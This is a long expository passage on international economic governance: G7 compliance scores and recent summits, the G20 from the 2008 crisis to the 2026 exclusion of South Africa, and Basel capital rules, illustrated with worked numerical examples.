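That mark comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of students, scholars and professionals based at the University of Toronto, which has published a report on compliance every year since 1996. Its volunteers first list the promises in a summit's documents. They choose some as priorities and then search public records for what each member did before the next summit. The scale is in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. The researchers average the marks and convert them into a percentage:

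percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

On the promise to put pressure on Russia, six members got +1, Japan got 0 and the United States got −1. The average is 5/8, or about 0.63, which converts to 81 percent. The score is high even though the United States, the member with the most power over Russia, failed. The conversion also makes slow governments look better than they are, because members that had started everything and finished nothing would score 50 percent.

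van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the marks for 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. For AI and related subjects there are three further figures. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports 74 percent compliance with the commitments on AI and quantum computing, and 91 percent for those on AI, quantum and digital subjects made at Kananaskis. But Scott, in *G7 France*, shows that the 74 percent rests on 22 promises about information technology in general. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, has a figure for AI alone, 92 percent.

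| Promises | Average | United States | Number assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, all summits | 78% | not given | not given |
| Digital technology, AI and quantum, all summits | 74% | 76% | 22 |
| AI alone, 2018–2023 | 92% | not given | 4 |
| All subjects, Kananaskis 2025 | 80% | 73% | 20 |
| AI, quantum and digital, Kananaskis 2025 | 91% | 84% | 6 |

The high scores for AI are weak evidence that the G7 can make AI safer. The six promises from Kananaskis were to:

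- help poorer countries close digital divides;
- pay for programmes that help small businesses adopt AI;
- promote investment in quantum technology;
- protect data against future quantum computers;
- train workers for the quantum industry;
- use AI in energy systems and supply chains.

Governments wanted to do most of these things anyway, so the promises have little depth, in the sense that Downs and colleagues used the term for treaties. None of the six requires a company to test a model or delay its release. The AI-only average includes a 2018 promise to retrain workers and a 2019 promise to share research.

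The scores also can't show that a summit caused anything. The coding manual doesn't require strict causality, so a government can get credit for fulfilling a promise by chance. The scoring can count against a member too, since it gets −1 if the researchers find no evidence at all. The researchers try to choose important and representative promises, but they may also consider whether information is available and whether a member could comply within a year. They can't score promises that the leaders avoided making.

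The scores are more useful for comparing members. The average fell from 92 percent after Apulia to 80 percent after Kananaskis, but the American score fell only from 75 to 73 percent, according to the G7 Research Group's figures for the two summits. Japan's fell from 90 to 65 percent, Germany's from 95 to 78 and France's from 90 to 73. The two sets of promises differ, so this doesn't prove that these governments became less reliable, but it does suggest that the Trump administration's non-compliance doesn't fully explain the lower average.

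### Charlevoix, Kananaskis and Évian

Trump has had a larger effect on what the leaders promise. At Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018, all seven countries agreed on a long communiqué after hard negotiations over trade. Trump then left for Singapore. When Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, told reporters that Canada would not be pushed around over American tariffs, Trump announced from his plane that he had told his officials not to endorse the communiqué.

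Mark Carney hosted the next Canadian summit, at Kananaskis, and planned it to avoid a repeat. Chatham House's *It's time to rethink the G7* (2025) describes his method. He left trade, climate change, global health and poverty off his list of priorities. He also replaced the communiqué with short statements on single subjects, so that if Trump disowned one, the others would still stand. A chair's summary, which the Americans did not have to approve, covered the rest. Trump went home a day early because of the fighting between Israel and Iran, and missed a discussion with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

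The leaders made 148 commitments at Kananaskis, down from 653 at Hiroshima in 2023 and 465 at Apulia. Almost half of the 148 were about AI and quantum technology. These subjects were easier to agree on partly because the leaders had changed what they said about them. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 commitments on AI at Charlevoix dealt with its risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement on AI.

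France took the approach further at Évian-les-Bains in June 2026. President Emmanuel Macron moved the summit to avoid a clash with Trump's birthday celebrations. He invited Kenya instead of South Africa, because Trump had threatened to stay away if South Africa came. France kept four subjects off the agenda: climate change, the future of the trading system, monetary and financial stability, and broad rules for digital technology. Trump stayed to the end and signed a statement that promised more air defences for Ukraine and stronger sanctions on Russia.

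The guests (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) played a larger part than usual. Their officials joined the sherpas' preparatory meetings, and France divided the results into nine declarations so that each guest could choose which to support. The table covers six of the nine declarations, using lists from the G7 Research Group and the published texts.

| Declaration | Countries outside the G7 that backed it |
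|---|---|
| Protecting children online | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Economic growth and global imbalances | Egypt, Kenya, South Korea |
| Development finance | Kenya, South Korea |
| Migrant smuggling | Kenya, South Korea |
| Drug smuggling | Brazil, South Korea |
| Critical minerals | Australia |

South Korea, a rich democracy and an American ally, backed five of the six statements. Brazil and India, which are also democracies, did not back the one on growth. The child safety statement was the only one that all five guests backed, and it consists mostly of requests for voluntary action by technology companies. Letting countries choose which statements to back is an easy way to widen support, but the least demanding promises tend to attract the most countries.

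### The missing countries

Macron wanted the Évian summit to focus mainly on global imbalances, the large and lasting gaps between what countries sell abroad and what they buy. One country's surplus is always matched by deficits elsewhere. These imbalances can become dangerous when deficit countries borrow heavily to pay for imports and lenders suddenly lose confidence. China has the largest surplus in goods, about $1 trillion a year, and the United States has the largest deficit.

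Macron therefore tried to bring China in. According to Ifri, a French research institute, Xi Jinping did not respond positively when Macron invited him in December 2025, and Japan worried about the signal that an invitation would send. France instead held a video conference on 11 June, four days before the summit, where Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China. Analysts at IDDRI, another French institute, wrote that observers saw his participation as merely symbolic and that China regards the G7 as a hostile club.

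In their statement on growth, the G7 leaders said that surplus countries should strengthen demand at home and deficit countries should save more and reduce their budget deficits. They made no specific offer to China, and none of them announced a change in their own policies. China's absence explains only the lack of an offer. The United States could have offered to borrow less, and Germany, which has a large surplus, could have offered to spend more. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official whose forecast Kirton quotes, had expected little from the summit and pointed out that no American president can make credible promises about the budget without Congress. A seat for China would have made a bargain possible, but the members would still have needed to offer changes in their own policies.

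The group's own weight has also declined. Hamre and colleagues calculate that its members produced 66.9 percent of the world's output in 1992 and 43.4 percent in 2022. They now have less than a tenth of the world's people. Kupchan (2025), in *The G-7 Is Outdated. But It Still Matters*, puts their share of output at more than half, but this is true only when counting all 27 countries of the European Union. Six of the nine leaders who attend are European, because the EU sends two presidents. Japan is the only Asian member, and no developing country belongs.

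The G7 can still freeze reserves and lend money with a smaller share of world output. The smaller share matters more when its leaders want other countries to adopt rules that those countries had no part in writing.

### Does the group depend on shared values?

Creon Butler, who proposes the third pole, argues in Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) that the G7 can use its influence only if its members share core values, trust each other enough and bar no subject from discussion. In his view, none of these conditions has held since Trump's second term began, and he sees this, rather than the group's size, as its real problem.

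The contrast between 2022 and 2025 supports his point about trust. Every member was still a democracy in 2025, but Trump had threatened the sovereignty of Canada and of Denmark, an EU country, and put tariffs on his allies. The group lost confidence that members would respect one another's borders and keep their promises, and having similar political systems was not enough to hold it together.

But Butler's claim goes too far as a general rule. In 2002 the G8 leaders, including Russia's president, pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, starting in Russia. Western governments then helped pay to dismantle Russian nuclear submarines and destroy chemical weapons. By then they had serious doubts about Russian democracy, but they wanted to keep the material from terrorists. Évian is a smaller example: the members agreed on Ukraine and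 critical minerals without meeting any of Butler's three conditions. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, concludes that cooperation there rested more on concrete strategic interests than on shared values.

Butler's third condition also looks more like a symptom than a cause. France barred climate change because the members disagreed about it, and discussing it would not have made them agree. Many successful groups bar almost every subject but one. But Butler has a point here, because a summit of leaders is supposed to deal with whatever is most urgent. A G7 that can't discuss financial stability or rules for digital technology is of limited use on the two problems that most need cooperation, even if its members work well together on minerals. The Évian leaders did, though, ask their finance ministers to keep discussing AI's risks to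 finance.

The G7's defenders give different arguments for it. Macron told reporters at the end of the summit that part of its success was "having a moment of unity" after months of division. Kupchan, a professor at Georgetown University, thinks the G7 is out of date without China and India but values it for being small and informal. He compares it to the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers of the nineteenth century kept the peace by consulting each other without a charter. The comparison supports the case for informality more than the case for shared values, because the Concert included both constitutional Britain and autocratic Russia. Kupchan wants more small groups that include both democracies and non-democracies, one of them on AI.

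Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, defends the G7 on AI. He argues that the United States needs its partners' help to protect its computer networks and stay ahead of China, and that AI companies want to avoid eight different sets of rules. If he is right, the members have a common interest in AI rules even under Trump. But part of that interest is in staying ahead of China, so the G7 is better suited to organising that competition than to agreeing on limits that China would also accept.

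### New members, or a meeting without the United States

Hamre and colleagues want to admit Australia and South Korea. The former sherpas they consulted said that a new member should share the group's political values, be a responsible steward of the world economy, bring useful capabilities and have the other members' trust. Both countries meet these criteria, and they do as well as or better than some existing members on the subjects that G7 leaders mention most. Admitting them would also make the group less European. Some former sherpas feared that each admission would make the next harder to refuse and the talks less frank.

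Adding the two countries would give the G7 little extra economic weight, because each produces less than 2 percent of the world's output. Their membership would also not bring China any closer to discussing its surplus. To address that, Hamre and colleagues propose regular meetings between G7 leaders and outside partners, including China. They also propose that the past, present and next hosts set the agenda together, so that work continues from one year to the next. In 2025, Hamre, Cha and the political scientist John Ikenberry also called for a permanent secretariat.

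Butler's proposals address the opposite problem, a member that blocks the rest. Before Évian he suggested that the other six could hold their own summit with guests, or invite countries such as Australia and South Korea to most of the meeting and treat the American president as a guest for the subjects he cared about. The second plan would end the American veto over the agenda. After Évian he suggested, more modestly, that France could have published extra declarations for the six and their partners to sign without asking the United States.

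France preferred not to risk alienating Trump, and the lower price cap of 2025 shows the case for and against that choice. The Europeans didn't need American permission to impose the cap on their own shipowners and insurers. But oil traders and banks fear American sanctions most, because most of the trade is in dollars. The six members other than the United States could also write rules for AI and apply them to any company that sells in their markets, but most of the leading developers would still be American or Chinese.

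## The G20: rivals cooperating in the 2008 crisis, and after it

The Asian financial crisis began in July 1997, when Thailand ran short of dollars and had to let its currency fall. Foreign lenders then pulled their money out of Indonesia and South Korea, and in 1998 Russia defaulted on its debts. These countries' troubles were hurting Western banks and exporters, but the G7's finance ministers had no regular meeting with their governments. In September 1999 the ministers announced a wider group for "systemically significant economies", and the G20 met for the first time that December in Berlin.

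The G7 picked the other members without publishing exact criteria. It wanted large economies from every part of the world, so it included China and also Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. Size was not the only consideration, since South Africa got a seat and Spain, whose economy was several times larger, did not. Thailand, where the 1997 Asian financial crisis had started, was also left out. The original members were nineteen countries and the European Union, and the African Union joined in 2023.

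Like the G7, the G20 has no charter or permanent staff. A different member presides each year, sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and sends the invitations. By custom, the host works with the previous and next hosts, an arrangement known as the troika. Finance ministers and central bankers prepare half of the business, and the leaders' sherpas prepare the rest. Joint declarations need every member's agreement and have no legal force. The group has no procedure for expelling a member or for stopping a host from leaving one out.

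### From finance ministers to leaders

The G20 remained a meeting of finance officials until Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed in September 2008. The G7 governments rescued their largest banks that October, but by then the crisis had spread to emerging economies, which were losing foreign loans and export orders. Some of them also had the money to help, and China alone held almost $2 trillion in foreign reserves. VoxEU, a website for economists, noted in 2009 that forecasters expected emerging and developing countries to provide all of the world's growth that year and the next, so a recovery plan needed to include them.

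President George W. Bush invited the G20's leaders to a summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008. By using an existing group, he avoided a dispute over whom to invite. A few days before the summit, China announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion) in extra public spending to revive its economy.

### The $1.1 trillion package

Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, hosted the second G20 leaders' summit in London on 2 April 2009. The leaders announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy in their statement, the *Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009). Most of it was to go through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency.

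| Part of the package | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF, tripling its lending resources to $750 billion | $500 billion | Japan and the EU had already promised about $100 billion each; the leaders named no lenders for the rest |
| New special drawing rights | $250 billion | The IMF would create them |
| More lending by development banks | at least $100 billion over three years | New capital and fuller use of existing capital |
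| Credit and guarantees for trade | $250 billion over two years | A mix of existing and additional funds |

Special drawing rights are a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members, which can exchange them for dollars and other major currencies. Each country's share depends on its quota, which is roughly its financial stake in the IMF. VoxEU calculated that emerging and developing economies would therefore get only $91 billion of the $250 billion.

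Critics quickly pointed out that much of the package was old. Khor (2009), in *Reality behind the hype of the G20 Summit*, cited an estimate by Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* that new commitments came to less than $100 billion, most of which would have been made without the summit. Amandla's *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (2009), an article critical of the IMF, gave a higher estimate, putting the new or guaranteed money at less than half of the total.

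They were right about what the leaders had settled on the day, but the IMF later got its money. It issued the special drawing rights in August 2009. By the next summit, in Pittsburgh that September, members had promised more than $500 billion in loans. China offered up to $50 billion, and Brazil, India and Russia offered $10 billion each. All four had few votes in the IMF and had often criticised it.

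Khor also objected to the terms of the IMF's loans, a problem that later payments could not fix. The leaders wanted the IMF to help poorer countries spend their way out of the recession, but its loans still required many of them to cut spending. In the week of the summit, the IMF was withholding money from Latvia until it made more cuts, although forecasters expected Latvia's economy to shrink by 12 percent that year.

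The emerging economies also waited a long time for their share of the bargain, which was more say in the IMF. The leaders promised it in London, and the members agreed in 2010 to shift voting power, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

### Stimulus and trade barriers

The London statement also described "an unprecedented and concerted fiscal expansion" that would reach $5 trillion by the end of 2010. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) probably gives the meetings too much credit when it attributes this stimulus to the coordination that preceded the summit. China's package predated the first leaders' summit, and President Obama had signed his, worth $787 billion, in February. Much of the $5 trillion also came from the recession itself rather than deliberate stimulus, because deficits grew as tax revenue fell and more people received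 unemployment benefits.

Britain and the United States wanted another round of spending, but Germany and France refused because of the debt it would create. According to PBS News Hour's *G20 Pledges New IMF Aid, Passes on Stimulus Moves* (2009), the leaders agreed on no new stimulus.

Some of any stimulus is spent on imports, so each government benefits from its neighbours' spending and is tempted to leave the spending to them. That temptation was weak in early 2009 because every large economy was in trouble. In China, about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. Most governments would have spent heavily whatever the others did, so their promise to spend did little to change what they spent, though seeing others do the same may have given them more confidence.

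The promise on trade required more of the leaders, because a tariff can protect jobs at home at other countries' expense. In Washington they had pledged to raise no new barriers to trade or investment for a year. By March 2009 World Bank researchers had counted 47 new trade restrictions worldwide, and 17 G20 members had imposed some of them. In London the leaders extended the pledge to the end of 2010 and promised to correct any breaches promptly. That September Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project, calculated that G20 governments had together broken the pledge once every three days on average.

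The record was no better by May 2016, when the World Trade Organization had counted 1,583 trade restrictions by G20 members since the crisis, of which they had removed only 387. The count includes duties that trade law allows, such as those on goods sold below cost, so not every restriction was a breach. Most were also small. In 2010 the organisation estimated that the new restrictions from one six-month period affected less than 1 percent of members' imports. World trade fell by 12 percent in 2009 and grew by almost 14 percent in 2010, whereas in the 1930s tariffs and quotas had helped keep trade low for years.

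The members often broke the pledge but avoided a trade war. The pledge was only one of several reasons they avoided one. World trade law already limited most of their tariffs, their manufacturers depended on imported parts, and governments that could spend more and cut interest rates had less need for tariffs.

In the G20's *Leaders' Statement* (2009) from Pittsburgh, the leaders recalled that people had feared "the edge of a depression". Their countries were all losing trade and jobs at the same time, and none could stop the losses alone. The crisis gave China and the United States a common but temporary interest, without changing what either believed about government.

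### Toronto and the end of the common interest

By 2010 the members no longer had the same problem. China's economy was growing by more than 10 percent a year and the euro area's by about 2 percent. Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, and in May European governments and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion. Germany and the new British government took Greece as a warning and announced spending cuts. Obama wrote to the other leaders before their June summit in Toronto to urge them not to withdraw economic support too soon.

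The Toronto declaration mostly favored cutting deficits. The advanced economies promised to at least halve their budget deficits by 2013 and to stop their debts from growing faster than their economies by 2016. The leaders made an exception for Japan and let each country choose its own pace, so governments that wanted to cut at once and those that wanted to wait could both accept the text.

The United States and Germany met the deficit target, while Britain and France missed it. But compliance was a poor measure of success here. IMF economists later found that forecasters had underestimated how much the early cuts would reduce growth, so some members might have done better by breaking the promise.

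That autumn the members began to treat one another's policies as a threat. The US central bank announced it would buy $600 billion of government bonds to support the American recovery, and Germany, China and Brazil complained that this would push down the dollar and hurt their exporters. The United States proposed that countries keep their external surpluses and deficits below 4 percent of GDP. Germany and China, which had the largest surpluses, both opposed a fixed limit. Germany was a democracy and a long-standing ally of the United States, but on this question it shared an interest with China, a one-party state.

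### More subjects, fewer decisions

Without an emergency, each host added its own subjects to the G20's agenda. Rieck Moncayo and Rischbieter write in the German analysis *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise* that the agenda now covers almost every field of global policy. They find that the G20's decisions are often too vague to have any effect, and think this undermines its legitimacy.

The group still managed some difficult work. In 2021 its leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large companies, although the G7 agreed in 2025 to exempt American companies from the main parts. The debt procedure that Subacchi praised China for joining produced a deal for Zambia, but Zambia applied in early 2021 and the governments it owed money to did not agree on terms until June 2023.

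Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set members against each other. President Biden wanted Russia out of the G20, but China and several other members objected, and the group could not overrule them. Finance ministers ended one meeting after another without a joint statement. At the summit in Bali that November, the leaders wrote that "most members" strongly condemned the war and that there were other views. A year later in New Delhi, they dropped the condemnation and kept only a general rule against seizing territory by force.

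The G7 froze Russia's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. It was the better group for punishing Russia, because Russia belongs to the G20 and would not have helped to plan its own punishment. But the G20's Bali declaration called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", and both Russia and China accepted it. A condemnation of nuclear threats means more when a government that has been making them accepts it, even though the declaration is not binding.

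### Hosts that leave members out

South Africa chose "solidarity, equality, sustainability" as the slogan for its 2025 presidency. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, skipped a meeting of foreign ministers because he considered the slogan anti-American, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*. President Trump then boycotted the Johannesburg summit. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin also stayed away, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* says the turnout of leaders was the lowest in the group's history. The other members adopted a declaration without American consent. The United States offered to send an embassy official for the handover of the presidency, but South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, refused, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

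Trump announced that November that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists his reasons. He accuses the government of persecuting the country's white minority, a claim the report calls baseless, and objects to its genocide case against Israel and its ties with Iran. He has also cited the quarrel over the handover. All but the last are judgements about a government's conduct and loyalties, the kind of test a values-based group applies. Trump has applied it unevenly, since he also invited Putin.

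The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) notes that the American list adds Poland. Poland's economy is more than twice the size of South Africa's, so it has a good claim to a seat on size alone, but adding it did not require removing South Africa.

The other members did little about South Africa's exclusion. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, urged Trump to invite the country, but its ambassador said in October that South Africa had moved on, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026) found that the African Union and other members interested in development put up little resistance as the United States dropped almost all of South Africa's agenda. Most governments probably had more to lose by missing a meeting with the United States than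 by meeting without South Africa.

The American presidency promised a narrower agenda centred on growth. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* covers the results up to early November 2026. Energy ministers reached four agreements by consensus, and innovation ministers adopted principles for new technologies. Finance ministers issued only a chair's statement, which records China's objections to paragraphs on economic risks and global imbalances. Trade ministers could not agree on forced labour or excess factory capacity. China took part in these talks, unlike those at Évian, where the G7 discussed the same imbalances, but the G20 still reached no bargain on them.

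The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes unnamed delegates who said that American negotiators wanted to remove poverty, gender and the energy transition from the declaration. One delegate thought the Americans mainly wanted a photograph of Trump with Xi. Even so, a summit that brings the two together could be worth more than a long declaration.

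Britain takes over as host in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) sets the summit for 27 and 28 November and makes economic stability its main aim. In UK Parliament's *G20* (2026), a written answer, the minister Kirsty McNeill looked forward to South Africa's "full participation". But Карпенко (2026), in *Премьер-министр Британии высказался о приглашении Путина на саммит G20 2027 года*, a report for Russian state television, writes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he will not invite Putin. That makes Britain the second host in a row to decide which members' leaders may come. Leaving out Putin is milder than barring a country, because ministers and aides have represented Russia at every summit since 2022. Britain would also have to arrest Putin if he came, under a warrant from the International Criminal Court.

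Rogers thinks Britain may have to rescue both the G20 and the idea of governing by consensus (*Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, 2026).

### Snower's platform for coalitions

The economist Dennis Snower thinks the G20 should give up on consensus for most purposes. He founded the Global Solutions Initiative, a network that advises the G7 and G20, and argues that the members' interests now differ too much for joint declarations to achieve much. In *Preparing for a new G20 alignment*, he proposes that the G20 become a platform on which smaller coalitions form, work with one another and grow, with different members going ahead on different subjects. The existing working groups, ministerial meetings and forums for business and civil society would support the coalitions, and the full group would keep them in touch. He wants Britain to begin the change in 2027.

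AI is one of Snower's main examples. American and European rules already differ, so he expects progress to come from coalitions on AI safety, data standards and systems that work across borders. In his article on the G7, he describes how such a coalition could enforce its rules. Members would accept monitoring and common standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Only those that met the standards would have access to the coalition's markets, financial systems and research networks. This access would be a club good, a benefit that can be withheld from outsiders, attached to the public good of safer AI.

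He is less clear about who should belong. In his G20 article he favours coalitions of jurisdictions that promote consumers' control over their data and the rule of law, which sounds like a test of values and might keep China out. Such a coalition could protect its own citizens' data well enough. For preventing accidents with frontier models, though, the main advantage of forming a coalition inside the G20 is that both the United States and China are members.

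The exclusion of South Africa weakens that advantage. Snower's platform is useful only if members can count on attending meetings, and a host can now exclude one for a year with few consequences. A host could also shut out a coalition by cancelling its working group or refusing to invite its chair. In the repeated game, a coalition that may not outlast the current presidency has a low δ, so its members have less reason to make promises that require sacrifice.

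A coalition could protect itself by choosing its own chair and members and paying its own staff. It would then need the G20 mainly to recruit members and win its leaders' support. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 leaders set up in London in 2009, already works this way, and no G20 host decides who attends its meetings.

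## The Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee: shared rules for rival banking systems

The Financial Stability Board monitors the whole financial system but leaves most rule-writing to specialised committees. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much of their own money banks need to cover losses. Both are based in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

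A bank failure led to the creation of the Basel Committee. On the afternoon of 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on exchange rate bets. Other banks had paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. It was still morning in New York, where the bank that handled Herstatt's dollars stopped paying them out. Banks that did not know which of their partners had lost money then held back their own payments.

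A failing bank can default on loans from foreign banks, or sell its assets so cheaply that the same assets lose value elsewhere. The German regulators who chose the hour of Herstatt Bank's closure in 1974 did not have to answer to anyone in New York. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, created the Basel Committee. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for banks' foreign branches between the home and host countries, according to the Committee's official history.

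### Why looser rules attract business

Governments kept competing after they divided responsibility. The money a bank lends comes partly from depositors and other lenders and partly from its shareholders. The shareholders' part, called equity, absorbs losses first, so shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders do.

Suppose lenders want 3 percent a year and shareholders want 10 percent. A bank that must fund 8 percent of each loan with equity pays

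0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 3 = 3.56 percent

for its money. If another government requires only 4 percent, its banks pay

0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 3 = 3.28 percent.

They can charge borrowers 0.28 percentage points less and win business from the first bank. The actual advantage is smaller because shareholders of a riskier bank want a higher return, but tax rules that favour debt and lenders' hopes of a government rescue preserve some of it. The second country gets the jobs and the tax revenue, while foreign banks bear part of the loss if its banks fail. The choice of capital rules is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier one over safety tests.

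By the 1980s Japanese banks, which held little equity, were rapidly taking business from American and British ones. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard, and foreign banks in New York and London clearly risked being held to it. Japan then agreed to a standard for the whole Committee. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, adjusted for risk. It aimed partly to remove what the Basel Committee calls "a source of competitive inequality". The countries involved were all democracies and most were allies, but it still took the threat of losing access to New York and London to get them to agree.

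### Members and methods

In 2008 the Committee had thirteen members, all rich countries. The financial crisis had started with their banks and under their rules, and the G20 leaders wanted emerging economies to have a say in the new ones. Risk.net reported the expansion in March 2009 in *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee*. The Committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, said it would help the Committee carry out "its core mission". The remaining G20 countries, Hong Kong and Singapore joined later that year. The Committee now has 45 central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, which include Hong Kong and the European Union.

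The Board's membership widened in the same way. The G7 founded its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 and added only five other financial centres. When the G20 leaders replaced the Forum with the Board at their London summit, they brought in the rest of the G20 and Spain. Members send officials from finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The largest economies have three seats each, and China, India, Brazil and Russia each received as many as the United States.

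Both bodies decide by consensus, and a separate group of central bank governors and heads of supervision must endorse the Basel Committee's major decisions. Neither body can make law. The Financial Stability Board (2026) states that its decisions "shall not be binding", and the Committee's standards have no legal force until members adopt them in their own jurisdictions.

The Board looks for weaknesses in the financial system, asks the specialised committees for rules to fix them, and checks whether members apply the results. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* lists the Basel rules, the largest banks, derivatives and lenders that are not banks among the subjects monitored most closely. Members review one another's progress, and an annex to the Financial Stability Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how far each has carried out the main reforms. The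 Board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. These banks must hold extra capital. Five of the 29 on the 2025 list are Chinese, so a group without China would have no influence over some of the world's most important banks.

### What a capital ratio measures

Basel III, the Committee's response to the 2008 crisis, requires a bank's core equity to be at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Core equity is mostly money that shareholders have paid in and profits that the bank has kept. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects how likely the asset is to lose value, then adding up the results.

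If a bank has 80 of business loans, weighted at 100 percent, and 50 of mortgages, weighted at 40 percent, its risk-weighted assets are 80 + (0.4 × 50) = 100. With 4.5 of core equity, its ratio is 4.5 percent, exactly the minimum. Depositors and other lenders fund the other 125.5 of its 130 in assets.

Now a borrower goes bankrupt and the bank loses a business loan of 3.

| | Before the loss | After the loss |
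|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 130 | 127 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 125.5 | 125.5 |
| Core equity | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 | 97 |
| Core equity ratio | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The bank can still repay everyone, but losing little more than 2 percent of its assets has wiped out two-thirds of its equity. To get back to the minimum, it must raise about 2.9 from shareholders, who may be reluctant, or cut its risk-weighted assets to 33. If many banks cut lending this way at once, even healthy companies can't borrow. Before the crisis, the minimum was in effect 2 percent, and a bank with 2 of core equity would have been insolvent after the same loss.

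Basel III adds a buffer of 2.5 percent, which brings the normal requirement to 7 percent. A bank may use the buffer in bad times but must then limit dividends and bonuses. Separate rules limit total borrowing and require banks to have enough cash to survive a month of withdrawals.

### From Basel to a bank in Mumbai

The Committee published the 4.5 percent minimum in December 2010, a month after the G20 leaders had endorsed the reforms in Seoul. India's central bank then set a stricter minimum of 5.5 percent in national rules that took effect in April 2013. These rules applied to the Mumbai-based Axis Bank, whose *Basel III disclosures for the quarter ended 30th June 2015* list a minimum of 5.5 percent, rising to 8 percent with the buffer by March 2019.

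The Committee also grades its members' rules. Experts from other countries compare each member's rules with the standard, and the Committee publishes a grade for each part and one overall. The four grades, from highest to lowest, are "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant" (National Law Review, *Basel Publishes Assessment Reports for the European Union and United States*, 2014). In June 2015 India received the highest grade on all 14 parts of its capital rules (Basel Committee, 2015).

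The Basel Committee gave China the highest overall grade in *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2). Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). It published its results for the United States and the European Union on the same day in December 2014, in separate reports that are both titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014).

| Member | Date of grade | Parts graded "compliant" | Overall grade |
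|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2013 | 12 of 14 | Compliant |
| India | June 2015 | 14 of 14 | Compliant |
| United States | December 2014 | 7 of 13 | Largely compliant |
| European Union | December 2014 | 8 of 14 | Materially non-compliant |

The EU complied with slightly more parts of the Basel rules than the United States did, but it failed badly on two important ones. It required too little capital for some loans to companies and governments, and it exempted certain derivatives from a charge for the risk that the other party might become less able to pay. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from a Brussels think tank, noted that every member graded by then was "compliant" except the EU and the United States. In the EU's defence, it applied the rules to thousands of banks of all sizes, while the United States applied the full version only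 to its largest.

The reviews changed some rules. Chinese regulators amended theirs in July 2013, partly because of the assessment that had begun that January, according to the Committee's report on China, quoted in beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations*. Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that national authorities had dealt with most of the 98 flaws the reviews found, though some were slow. But a member that ignores a bad grade suffers little more than embarrassment, and the EU kept its exemption for derivatives.

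Chinese and Indian banks were not necessarily safer than European ones. The Basel Committee's *Basel III implementation assessments of India and South Africa* (2015) explains that the grades take no account of how regulators supervise banks in practice. Within months of India's perfect score, its central bank began forcing banks to disclose bad loans they had concealed. Bad loans rose from about 4 percent of all loans in early 2015 to about 11 percent in 2018. In 2019 China had to take over Baoshang Bank, which had lent more than 150 billion yuan to companies linked to its main shareholder and could not recover the money.

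### Are banks safer?

Large banks have much more equity than they did in mid-2011, when their average core equity ratio, by the Basel III definition, was about 7 percent. At the end of 2025 it was 13.9 percent, according to the Committee's figure reported in *Basileia III* (Alves, 2026). If the bank in the example had started with 13.9 of core equity, a loss of 3 would have left it with a ratio of about 11 percent, and it could have gone on lending.

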